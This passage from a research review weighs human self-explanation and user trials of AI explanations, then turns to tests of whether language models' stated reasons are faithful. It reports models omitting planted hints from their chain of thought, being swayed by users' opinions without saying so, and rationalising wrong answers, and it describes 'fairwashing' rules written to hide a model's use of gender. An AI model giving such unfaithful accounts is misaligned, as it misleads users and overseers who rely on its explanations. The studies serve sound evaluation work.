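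The two bodies of evidence are easier to reconcile than the conclusions drawn from them. Morris's participants saw every attribute labelled in a table, were told to pay attention to how they were choosing, and then had to say how much each attribute counted. Nobody asked them about influences missing from the table, which were the kind Nisbett and Wilson looked for. A technician who ran the data centre by hand could probably say whether heat or alerts had affected their decisions more, but might never realise that they shut racks down more readily towards the end of a shift.

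### An empty reason at the copying machine

Listeners need to be discerning if speakers are only partly reliable, but a famous experiment seems to show that they pay little attention to what speakers say. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) studied 120 people who were about to use a copying machine at a New York university. An experimenter with 5 or 20 pages asked to go first. Some people heard only the request, some also heard the empty reason "because I have to make copies", and others heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush". The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

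| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% of 15 people agreed | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large | 24% of 25 people agreed | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

Langer and colleagues argued that when little is at stake, people follow a script of agreeing to a favour if they are given any reason, and that they start to think about the reason when agreeing would inconvenience them.

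The samples are too small to support much of this. For small favours, only five more people agreed after an empty reason than after no reason. The statistician Andrew Gelman calculates in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) that this difference of 33 percentage points has a standard error of 14, which makes it barely distinguishable from chance. The claim that empty reasons work for small favours but not for large ones rests on a contrast of 33 points with a standard error of 19. For large favours, only four more people agreed after a real reason than after an empty one. Ignoring the size of the favour, 37.5% agreed without a reason, 50% with an empty one and 62.5% with a real one, which gives little reason to think content is irrelevant. Nearly everyone granted the small favour after an empty reason, so a real reason could hardly have raised agreement further.

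Gelman cites a 1985 paper by Valerie Folkes, whose experiments at copying machines did not reproduce the result. People agreed less often when the reason was something the speaker could control ("I don't want to wait") than when it was not ("I feel really sick"), so they were paying attention to the reason's content. Her wording differed from the original, and Langer and colleagues replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not". That is a much weaker claim than the one that made the study famous, that "because" works whatever reason follows it.

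Letting someone copy five pages is also very different from feeling that one understands something. A person might recognise that the reason was empty but decide that it wasn't worth an argument. Finding out whether empty explanations from an AI system work would require trials with users.

### Feeling informed

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil measured the feeling of understanding more directly in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002). They asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. People then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated their understanding again, and the ratings fell. The first group was only 16 Yale graduate students, but later groups in the same paper showed the same drop. The drop was much smaller for facts such as the names of capital cities, and there was little or none for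 procedures and the plots of films. Rozenblit and Keil called the effect the illusion of explanatory depth. They suggested that people who can see or picture a device's parts mistake this for knowing how the parts work together.

The drop replicates well. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio found it again for political policies in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (2021), which covered about a thousand people in three preregistered studies, with methods and predictions set in advance. They did not confirm an earlier finding that people also became less extreme in their views. The drop supports Trout's doubts about the sense of understanding, and writing out the steps is close to the test of skill that De Regt would use instead.

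In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and colleagues tested whether irrelevant neuroscience makes explanations more satisfying. Participants read about psychological findings, such as people's tendency to overestimate how many others know a fact that they know themselves. Each finding came with either a good explanation or a bad one that merely restated it. Half of the explanations also mentioned brain scans or brain regions, which added nothing to the logic. The 81 people without training in neuroscience rated the bad explanations as unsatisfying on their own, but as slightly satisfying when they mentioned the brain. The 22 students on a neuroscience course were also swayed by the irrelevant neuroscience. The 48 experts were not, and they rated good explanations lower when these included it.

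Elizabeth Bennett and Peter McLaughlin combined 60 experiments in *Neuroscience explanations really do satisfy* (2024) and found that this effect is small but reliable, though its size varied a good deal from study to study. It was larger when researchers asked how satisfying an explanation was than when they asked how convincing it was or asked people to reach a verdict as mock jurors. Pictures of brains had less effect than text. Emily Hopkins, Weisberg and Jordan Taylor reported in *The seductive allure is a reductive allure* (2016) that people also rate explanations in other sciences more highly when they include irrelevant information from a more fundamental science, such as chemistry in an explanation of something biological.

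### When simplicity and purpose are good guides

People also like explanations with few causes. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (2007), Tania Lombrozo described alien patients with two symptoms. One disease could cause both symptoms, or two diseases could each cause one. People tended to prefer the single disease, and many still chose it when the stated frequencies made two diseases more likely.

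Preferring one cause to two makes sense when the possible causes are about equally common and arise independently. If each disease affects 1% of the population, one person in 100 has the single disease and only one in 10,000 has both of the others. But if the single disease affects 1% and the other two affect 15% each, 2.25% of people (0.15 × 0.15) have both, more than twice as many as have the single disease. When a model receives thousands of inputs and was trained to use whichever improved its predictions, there is little reason to expect that only one or two mattered.

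People also find explanations that cite a purpose satisfying. Deborah Kelemen and Evelyn Rosset found in *The Human Function Compunction* (2009) that adults accept more false explanations such as "the sun makes light so that plants can photosynthesise" when they have to answer quickly. Kelemen and other colleagues later found the same effect of time pressure in professional physical scientists. A purpose is a good guide to how something works if someone designed it for that purpose and the design succeeded. From "to keep the room at 20 degrees" we learn most of what we need to know about a working thermostat. "To protect the rack" correctly describes what the data-centre agent's designers wanted, but the agent leaves a hot rack running when the alert is silent.

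Detail from a more basic science can also be a reasonable sign that an explanation is good, since people who can name the brain region involved have often studied the subject. The sign loses its value once anyone can add the detail without having studied the subject. The same is true of a simple story or a worthy purpose. These features are useful clues when whoever offers the explanation has had to test it in some other way, but much less useful when the explanation was offered because it had them.

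### Whether machines face a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue that because people so often rationalise, it may be unfair to expect better of machines. Their paper, *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), is an earlier statement of Zerilli's view that machines should generally meet the same standard of explanation as people. In it they review evidence that human decision-making is far from transparent, and worry that regulators overestimate how much of it people can report. They conclude that we should prefer to explain machines in terms of beliefs and wants rather than inner workings.

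The argument succeeds against anyone who would reject a machine as opaque and give its work to a person who is just as opaque. A bank that scraps its scoring system because nobody can explain the scores will have to rely on loan officers, whose stated reasons may not be their real ones. The bank should compare the quality of both their decisions and their explanations with the system's.

It is less successful as a case for accepting good reasons in place of actual ones. People's tendency to rationalise could equally be a reason to trust their explanations less, and in some matters we already do. Researchers who suspect employers of discrimination send them applications that differ only in the applicant's name, rather than relying on what the employers say. The premise that people rationalise also looks weaker than it did in 2019, because Morris's participants were good at reporting what had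 influenced their choices.

Machines are also easier to test than people. Maier had to compare groups of people to establish that his hint worked, whereas engineers can test a machine's decision by rerunning it. It is therefore more reasonable to ask engineers for the actual cause of a machine's decision than to ask a person for the actual cause of their own.

Giving a reason can also constrain what a person does later. A manager who refuses one request for leave because the team is short-staffed will find it awkward to refuse the next when the team is at full strength. Colleagues remember reasons and hold people to them, so the manager may end up acting on a reason that began as a rationalisation. The data-centre agent's remark about temperature doesn't constrain its next decision unless its designers have made it do so. Listeners also have long experience of how human reasons go wrong,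 for example through favouritism or tiredness, but few would have guessed that bits of tape could make a detector miss a stop sign.

Scale also matters. If one loan officer dislikes a certain postcode, an applicant can try another branch, but a scoring system that has learned to mark the postcode down will do so at every branch that uses it. This difference is smaller where the loan officers share a prejudice.

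In *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022), Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard that places higher demands on algorithms than on people in certain kinds of situation. But a single standard could lead to much the same demands. Under one such standard, anyone who answers for a decision would have to tell others its actual cause whenever they need to know it and it can be found with reasonable effort. A bank would then have to explain more about its scoring system's decisions than about its loan officers' decisions, because it can rerun the system to find the cause.

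## Trials in which people use explanations from AI

An explanation from an AI system can mislead its user in two ways. It can be wrong about why the system gave its answer, as when the data-centre agent cites heat but was responding to an alert. It can also persuade the user of a false answer. Suppose a rack is dangerously hot and the agent reports that it is safe because the fans are at full speed. An operator who believes this will leave the rack running, and the damage will be the same whether or not the agent based its report on the fan speed.

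Trials with users often don't distinguish between these errors. Readers can separate them by checking what the participants had to judge. If participants judged whether a headline was true or a mole was cancerous, the trial can show how much an argument changed their judgement, but not whether they understood the system. To test understanding, researchers have to ask about the system itself, such as what it relied on or what it will do next.

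### Persuasive arguments for false answers

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, asked 589 people in the US to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system gave participants a verdict, which was sometimes wrong, and they could revise their rating. Some participants received only the verdict, and others also received an explanation. The researchers produced the explanations by having GPT-3, an early language model, complete phrases such as "This is false because" for both true and false headlines. They called an explanation deceptive if it argued for the wrong verdict.

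A wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72, so the verdict alone accounted for about 70% of the total effect.

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They had not preregistered this comparison, and the difference may come from the limits of the rating scale. Someone who rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but can move down by three after a deceptive one. The comparison with verdicts given without explanations doesn't have this problem, so it is the more reliable result.

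Participants paid some attention to content. A deceptive explanation of a false headline was 0.35 points less effective if its reasons, even if true, would not have established the verdict. That reduction was about as large as the effect deceptive explanations had added. This is evidence against the popular reading of the copying-machine study, that people will accept any reason. But bad logic made no significant difference for true headlines, and people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were, if anything, easier to persuade of a false headline about it.

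The researchers chose the verdicts and used GPT-3 to write arguments for them, so the explanations could not misdescribe how an AI system had reached a verdict.

A larger medical study has a similar but less obvious limit. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, trained image classifiers to diagnose skin conditions from photographs. They then gave each photograph and diagnosis to GPT-4V, a language model that can also process images, and asked it to write an explanation. GPT-4V had no information about how the classifier had reached the diagnosis. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department.

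In one experiment, 623 people without medical training looked at 12 photographs and judged whether each showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. Everyone saw the prediction and confidence of an AI classifier, which was right about ten of the 12. Some people also saw a heat map of the image regions that contributed to the prediction, others saw similar images with the same label, and others read GPT-4V's explanation. Average accuracy rose from 69.7% without the AI to 75.8% with it. The table gives the change in percentage points for each kind of help.

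| What people saw | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations helped most when the classifier was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. The extra harm compared with the prediction alone was only just statistically significant (p = 0.035), and the four kinds of help did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. Still, the pattern counts against the hope that explanations will help people catch errors. The heat maps and similar images came from the classifier's computations. The written explanations were the least closely tied to those computations but influenced people the most, perhaps because prose is easier to follow than a heat map.

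Whether written explanations help on balance depends on how often the classifier is right. If it is right in a share p of cases, the average change in accuracy is

13.4p − 21.1(1 − p),

which is positive when p is above about 0.61. Compared with the prediction alone, written explanations come out ahead when p is above about 0.58. Both figures assume that people would respond to a worse classifier in the same way, which they might not. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told MIT News that people did better overall because the team was able to train very good models for this task, as Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*.

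The written explanations rarely invented anything. In one case the classifier mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". The mole did look abnormal, and asymmetry is a real warning sign, but a person without training had no way to know how much weight to give it. Three dermatologists also rated the quality of the explanations. When the classifier was right, people given poorly rated written explanations did about 12 points better than people given poorly rated heat maps. This suggests that people given the written explanations were accepting the conclusion without weighing the reasoning.

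### Whether expertise protects people

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming the skin disease in each of 12 photographs. Without the AI, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. The prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points and the written explanation by 17.7, although the difference was not significant. Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation came with them. Zewe quotes Xu's interpretation that clinicians check an explanation against a diagnosis they already have in mind, whereas lay people use it to form one.

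That may be right, but the accuracy figures are weak evidence for it. Unaided, these doctors were wrong almost nine times in ten, and switching from one wrong diagnosis to another does not lower accuracy. Most of the harm that bad advice could do would therefore not have shown up in these figures.

The researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The share of people who were right only when the AI was right was about seven points higher among the students than among the physicians. This comparison is better because both groups did the same task, but it counts people as deferring to the AI even if they just didn't know the answer. When physicians saw the AI's suggestion before making their own diagnosis, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose most with written explanations, by 19 points.

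Written explanations did help the physicians better match their confidence to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49, compared with 0.08 when they had no AI. For a doctor who must decide when to refer a patient to a specialist, that could matter more than a few points of accuracy.

Specialists have also benefited. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when explanations came with them, a small effect (0.29 standard deviations). The score averages accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles. With explanations, 34 of the dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. In an earlier trial, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations also increased dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the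 system, but a trust score does not measure whether the system deserves that trust.

### Wrong accounts of why a system answered

In the master's thesis *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning* (LUT University, Finland), Aziz (2026) tested directly whether people can recognise a faithful explanation. Eight people rated explanations for 100 classifications of possible hate speech. They saw each classification in four forms: the bare output of a classifier called BERT, and three explanations by a GPT language model, which worked alone, with BERT's label, or with both the label and SHAP scores for the importance of each word. The raters' scores for faithfulness had almost no correlation with measured faithfulness (below 0.03).

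The thesis's measure of faithfulness is doubtful. Aziz took the standard from HateXplain, a collection of posts in which human annotators had marked the words that justified their own verdicts. An explanation therefore scored well if it picked the words that people would pick, which is closer to what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. If BERT had classified a post by an innocuous word that often appears in hateful posts, an explanation that highlighted this word would be faithful but would score badly. The thesis shows that eight raters did not track the annotators' choices, but not whether they could have tracked which words BERT relied on.

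Aziz also found, without relying on that measure, that trust in explanations of wrong classifications was 96% to 98% as high as trust in explanations of right ones. This is evidence about arguments for false answers, and it agrees with the result for lay people in the skin study.

In 2020, Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, so they knew what it relied on. They then explained it with rules that matched most of its decisions but mentioned neither race nor gender. People familiar with bail decisions were much more willing to trust the model after seeing these rules than after seeing rules that revealed its use of race and gender. Participants who saw the first set were wrong about what the model used, even though those rules matched most of its decisions.

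An explanation may win trust without containing any information, true or false. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, describe a 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues in which "placebic" explanations, which convey no information, could affect trust about as much as real ones.

Spillner and colleagues then ran their own trial, with a different outcome. They asked 80 people to guess whether ten old entries in the Eurovision Song Contest had finished first or last, using the lyrics and a 20-second clip. Participants then saw predictions from a fictitious AI, which the researchers had set so that exactly half were right and many would contradict the participant. Forty people also received bogus explanations. To produce these, the researchers chose a line of the lyrics at random, told ChatGPT that it had influenced the prediction most, and asked for an explanation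 of why.

Seven of the 40 people with explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 without. Yet the group with explanations reported slightly more trust in the AI, with a median of −0.22 against −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2. Only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire.

The trial is too small to show that bogus explanations make people more careful. The difference in switching is 7.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 9, so the data are also consistent with the explanations making switching moderately more common. The group with explanations had also guessed better before seeing any of them (70% right against 63%), and so had less reason to change its answers.

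The trial is more informative about whether people notice that an explanation is unfaithful. Participants knew that the AI was supposed to have only the artist's name, the country and the lyrics, yet some of the explanations praised the singer's delivery or the song's tempo. People could have caught this error by reading carefully, without testing the system, but nobody remarked on it. Of the 23 people who commented on the explanations, most found them at least somewhat plausible, and one noticed that they contradicted each other.

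### When behaviour and reported trust disagree

An earlier trial seems to show that people do respond to how faithful an explanation is, even if they don't report it. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, asked people to label 15 tweets as offensive or not, then to label them again after seeing a classifier's labels. Of the 327 participants, 286 gave usable data. They were divided among three classifiers, which were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Some participants also saw highlights on the four words in each tweet that had most influenced the classifier, while others saw four random words highlighted or no highlights.

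The researchers checked the highlights by giving the classifier only the highlighted words. The most accurate classifier gave the same label as it had for the full tweet 98% of the time when it saw only the influential words, and 74% of the time when it saw only random words. The table gives the results for people who used that classifier. The last two columns show how often they adopted the classifier's label when they had the chance to.

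| Highlighted words | Mean reported trust | Switched to a right label | Switched to a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential | 2.7 | 32% | 36% |
| Random | 2.7 | 19% | 17% |
| None | 3.0 | 26% | 6% |

People reported the same trust whether the highlighted words had influenced the classifier or were random, but they followed the classifier about twice as often when the words had influenced it. They accepted its wrong labels as readily as its right ones, so faithful highlights did not protect them from error. The words that influenced the classifier probably also looked offensive to people, which made its labels persuasive even when they were wrong.

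These results rest on small numbers. A classifier that is right 97% of the time gives each person about one chance to accept one of its mistakes. With roughly 32 people in each group, the last column represents about 12, 5 and 2 people. Papenmeier and colleagues call their behavioural measure ambiguous and want others to validate it.

Another problem is that the unfaithful explanations, which highlighted random words, also looked like nonsense. Participants may have been responding only to how sensible the highlights looked, without sensing whether they matched the classifier. Papenmeier and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest testing explanations that look meaningful but are unfaithful.

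This partly reconciles the trials. People followed bad explanations written in fluent prose, as in the headline and skin studies, but were less impressed by random highlights. With the classifier that was right 76% of the time, random highlights lowered reported trust from 2.6 to 2.2, while faithful ones left it unchanged. People had little trust in the classifier that was nearly always wrong, whatever explanation came with it. They seem able to detect an explanation that looks absurd and a system that is usually wrong, but there is much less evidence that they can detect a false explanation that looks sensible.

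The Eurovision trial does not fit this pattern, since its bogus explanations were fluent too. This may be due entirely to chance. But the imaginary AI was right only half the time, people had strong impressions of their own about the question, and hardly anyone in either group followed its advice. An explanation can't do much to increase reliance on advice that people have already decided to ignore. Giving their own answers first probably isn't enough to explain why they ignored it, because Danry's participants also gave their own rating first and changed it anyway.

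How much people say they trust an AI is a poor guide to how often they follow it. In the Eurovision trial, the group that reported more trust followed the AI no more often. In the tweet trial, participants who saw no explanation reported the most trust in the accurate classifier and were the least likely to follow it when it was wrong. Questionnaires measure trust in the system in general, while a decision concerns one answer that the person may have independent reasons to doubt. Both results come from small samples, so the size of the gap between reported trust and behaviour is uncertain.

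A better test of whether users can recognise a correct explanation would use two equally convincing ones, only one of which is true of the system. Spillner and colleagues planned to compare bogus and faithful explanations of similar plausibility. In the data-centre example, half the operators might be told that the agent responds to heat and half that it responds to the alert. All of them could then predict what the agent will do with a hot rack whose alert is silent, and some could try it on such a rack. If Jacovi and Goldberg are right that nobody can judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it, only the operators who tried the agent would find out whether theirs was true.

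### What people prefer and what they learn

People also like explanations of machines' behaviour that cite a purpose. In Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues' *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2025), 54 people wrote explanations of what a car did in short animated videos, and 382 others rated them. The best predictor of a high rating was how much the rater thought the explanation referred to the car's goals, desires or intentions. The explanation that a car stopped at a crossing because it was obeying traffic laws and keeping pedestrians safe scored 4.8 out of 5. It made no difference whether the writer had been told that the car was self-driving.

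However, explanations scored no higher when writers were asked for a purpose than when they were asked for a cause. Both requests produced explanations that scored slightly higher than descriptions of what would have made the car act differently. Most writers mixed several kinds of explanation whatever the instructions, so a preference for purposes does not necessarily mean a dislike of causes.

The trial could not test whether the favourite explanations were correct, because the researchers had animated the cars and no driving system controlled them. If a real car stopped at the crossing because its software misclassified a shadow as a wall, the explanation "to keep pedestrians safe" would be incorrect but would probably still please most passengers.

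Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, analysed ratings by 206 people of 30 explanations that stated what change would have led to a different outcome. The best predictors of satisfaction were whether the suggested change was feasible and whether the rater believed it would bring about the outcome. So people care whether an explanation is correct, at least in that they are more satisfied when they believe it. But they were rating written scenarios and could not make the change to see whether the outcome followed.

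People's satisfaction with explanations can also fail to match their understanding, even when every explanation is true. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, tested 127 people with a simulated app that judged whether someone had drunk too much to drive. The app used a standard formula based on five facts, including the person's weight and how much they had drunk. During training, people guessed the app's verdict in a series of cases and then saw the right answer. One group also read a causal explanation, such as "John was over the limit because he drank 5 units". Another read a counterfactual explanation, such as that John would have been under the limit with 3 units. A third read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then predicted the app's verdicts on new cases without help.

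This design tests understanding of the system, which most of the other trials do not. People who had read counterfactual explanations predicted what the app would do better than people who had read none, but no better than people who had read causal explanations. The counterfactual group was more satisfied with its explanations than the causal group, and trusted them more. A company that chose between the two types by asking its users would pick counterfactual explanations, and its users would be happier but no better at predicting what the app does.

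The preference is not universal, since counterfactual explanations were the least popular kind for the animated cars. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people treat a car in traffic as an agent with goals, but see no need to treat an app that applies a simple rule that way.

Warren and colleagues describe another trial in which explanations made people feel that they understood a system better, although they predicted it no better than people without explanations and tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong. Domnich and colleagues cite the opposite result from Wang and Yin, whose participants predicted a system more accurately after counterfactual explanations. Their confidence in the system did not reliably increase, so a satisfaction survey could easily have missed what they had learned.

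## Behavioural tests of the reasons AI systems give

Researchers can check an AI system's explanation with a counterfactual test, in which they change one factor, such as by muting an alert in a data centre, and see whether the system's behaviour changes. If the behaviour changes and the explanation didn't mention that factor, the explanation left out a cause. If the behaviour stays the same and the explanation cited the factor, the factor probably didn't matter, unless another factor was enough by itself to produce the behaviour.

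### One trial, step by step

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a small case involving Qwen3-8B, a language model that can write out its reasoning before it answers. The model's task was to pick two of the 14 television shows listed in the prompt and write a short story about them.

The researchers collected 30 responses to the prompt, and the model picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all of them. Its stated reason was that the show had been "a big hit". To test whether the show's position in the list could explain the choice instead, the researchers moved it from first to last and collected another 30 responses. The model picked it in only four.

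Since the show was equally famous at the beginning and end of the list, the drop can be explained by its position, which the model had not included in its reasoning. If the model had picked two of the 14 shows at random, it would have included any given show about 14% of the time. It picked this one four out of 30 times (13%) when the show was at the end of the list, so fame seems to have given the show no advantage there.

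Fame may still have mattered in the trial, since the model might favour the first show only if it is well known. Putting an obscure show first would test this. But anyone who believed the stated reason would have predicted the wrong result when the list was reordered. The shoppers who chose the right-most stockings and praised the quality similarly misjudged the reason for their own choice.

### Surrogates that hide the cause

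Researchers were testing explanations before language models could write them. Much of the early work concerned surrogate models such as LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. To explain a system f's output for an input x, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g).

The first term, L, measures how badly g matches f on altered copies of x, and πₓ gives more weight to the copies most like x. The second term, Ω, penalises complexity, such as the number of features in the equation. The formula does not require g to rely on the same factors as f.

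A dishonest company could take advantage of this. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, imagine a company that has to explain an unfair model to the people who are suing it. They trained a model on US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The share of people it predicted to be high earners differed by 13 percentage points between men and women. They then searched for short lists of if-then rules that minimised

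(1 − β) × error + β × unfairness + λ × length,

where error is the share of the model's decisions that the rules get wrong, and β sets how much fairness counts against accuracy. The best list matched 90.8% of the model's decisions, but its gap between men and women was only 5.8 points. An auditing tool ranked gender as the second most important factor in the original model and the least important in the rules.

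The rules got fewer than one in ten decisions wrong but hid more than half of the gap. A fidelity score weights all errors equally, so it can't show that they are concentrated in the cases that matter most to the people suing. The result was weaker for a model that predicted reoffending, whose decisions the best rules matched only 74.8% of the time.

Aïvodji and colleagues also produced a separate explanation for each woman whom the income model had rejected, and could always find rules that agreed with the rejection and treated men and women equally. This result is limited, because a rule that rejected everyone similar to her would do both. In a more worrying follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2021) found that the misleading rules could also rationalise later decisions about other people, and that the method carried over to other models. An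 auditor who sees only the rules and the decisions would struggle to detect that the rules were misleading, but one who could run the original model could change only an applicant's recorded gender and check whether the decision changed.

### Planted hints

Researchers can plant a cause for a language model's answer and check whether that cause appears in its explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts the experiments that made this method popular. Turpin and colleagues (2023) arranged the examples in multiple-choice prompts so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their chains of thought never mentioned the pattern and instead contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

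Chen and colleagues (2025) put a suggested answer, or hint, in the prompt. Models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, summarise the same work as finding less than 20%, presumably because the rate was lower for some kinds of hint. Barez and colleagues cite a study by Chua and Evans in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3, which had not been trained to reason at length, 7%. The rate evidently depends on the hint as well as the model. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so current models may have quite different rates.

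Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe the procedure before criticising it. They ask a model a question and record its answer. They then pick one of the other options at random and ask again, adding the hint that a Stanford professor thinks this option is right. If the model switches to the professor's answer, a second language model checks whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. With three small models, the reasoning failed this check in at least 80% of these cases. When they gave the hint less openly, by marking the option with black squares or putting the answer in the prompt's metadata, it failed in nearly all cases.

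These percentages are rough. When Zaman and Srivastava read the reasoning themselves, they found that only 36% of what the checking model had marked as mentioning the hint did so, and that the model had found only 31% of the reasoning that mentioned it. They repeated their later tests on reasoning that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

Another problem is that the method counts only cases in which the hint changed the answer, so an explainer that always blamed the hint would get a perfect score. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this by including cases in which the hint made no difference. They showed models posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and added the user's own opinion. In half of the cases the opinion had changed the model's verdict, and in the other half the model would have agreed anyway. Two Qwen models, asked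 to explain their verdicts, almost never cited the user's opinion. Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model from Anthropic, read the same conversations and cited it every time. None of the three did better than chance at telling when the opinion had mattered.

A planted hint is also an unusual cause, because it is short, stands out from the rest of the prompt, and points directly to an answer. A model might be better at reporting causes that are part of the task, as the people choosing homes to rent were. But it might be worse at reporting causes in an ordinary conversation, where dozens of details could have had an effect.

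### Explanations of everyday behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues built a system to find causes that nobody had planted. It ran several models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users' conversations. Another language model read the responses and picked out unexpected behaviour. An AI agent then tried five to 15 edits to the prompt to find the cause.

In one investigation, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in a user's script. The function, randomNum, multiplies a random fraction by the first number it receives, rounds down and adds the second, so with 10 and 2 it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, for instance by giving it as 2 to 9. The script called the two numbers "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in one of 30 responses.

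The agent then ruled out other explanations. Gemma made the mistake just as often when it was given the function without the rest of the script, so the rest of the script didn't cause it. Renaming only one of the two numbers removed most of the errors, so the mistake depended largely on the two names appearing together. The names "upper" and "lower" produced errors 57% of the time. A code comment explaining what each number did barely reduced the errors. A programmer could use these results to predict quite well which other functions Gemma would misread.

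Karvonen and colleagues asked two Qwen models why they had behaved as they did, then gave the answers to five other models, which had to predict whether particular edits would change the behaviour. These five models predicted no better with the explanations than with the conversation alone. In a related test, tools that read a model's internal activity did not improve predictions either. The result for explanations seems to contradict Mayne and colleagues, who found that explanations from 18 models did help observers predict those models' behaviour.

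The difference probably comes from what each team sampled. Mayne's models classified cases described by a table of facts, while Karvonen's system looked for surprising behaviour. If that is the reason, models explain their routine decisions better than their odd ones, which are the ones operators mostly ask about. Karvonen and colleagues' main results also leave out most of the effects they measured, including those with no coherent cause and those where an edit changed several things at once. Behaviour that results from many small influences may be even harder to explain.

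Prediction scores also have a weakness, as Hong and Roth (2026) show in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. They had GPT-5-mini predict how three small models would answer a second question about a passage, given an explanation of each model's answer to the first. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

| Explanation of the first answer | Gain |
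|---|---|
| Fixed template naming the most influential sentence | 10 to 17 |
| Fixed template naming the most influential words | −1 to 1 |
| Influential passages, rewritten as fluent prose | 2 |
| Reason the model wrote after answering | 3 to 4 |
| Reasoning the model wrote before answering | 18 to 24 |

The fluent version, though meant to be easier to read, helped much less than the clumsy template, so fluency is a poor sign that an explanation will be useful. The large gain from step-by-step reasoning is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it looks, because Hong and Roth found that one model's reasoning also helped predict other models' answers. Llama-3's reasoning added 24 points when GPT-5-mini was predicting Llama-3's answers and 18 when it was predicting those of the other two models. About three-quarters of the gain therefore seems to have come from information about the passage,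 which would help anyone predict any competent reader's answers. An explanation can score well by explaining the task, even if it says little about the model.

### Explanations that look more human

If people prefer explanations that cite what they would have cited themselves, developers may be tempted to ask models for such explanations. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when models are asked for them. The experiment comes closest to directly measuring a trade-off between satisfaction and correctness, because it scores the same explanations for both.

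One study tested ten models from the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, and whether one statement followed from another. In each trial, the model gave a verdict, tried to reverse it by editing the text as little as possible, and then judged the edited text without being told where it came from. For example, a model that called "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" negative might change the adjectives to "engaging" and "enjoyable". The edit serves as the explanation because it implies that the changed words determined the verdict.

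Kalyvas and colleagues counted an explanation as faithful if the verdict flipped. To measure how human an explanation looked, they calculated the share of the edits that fell within passages people had marked as evidence for the right answer. They also measured how much of the original text remained.

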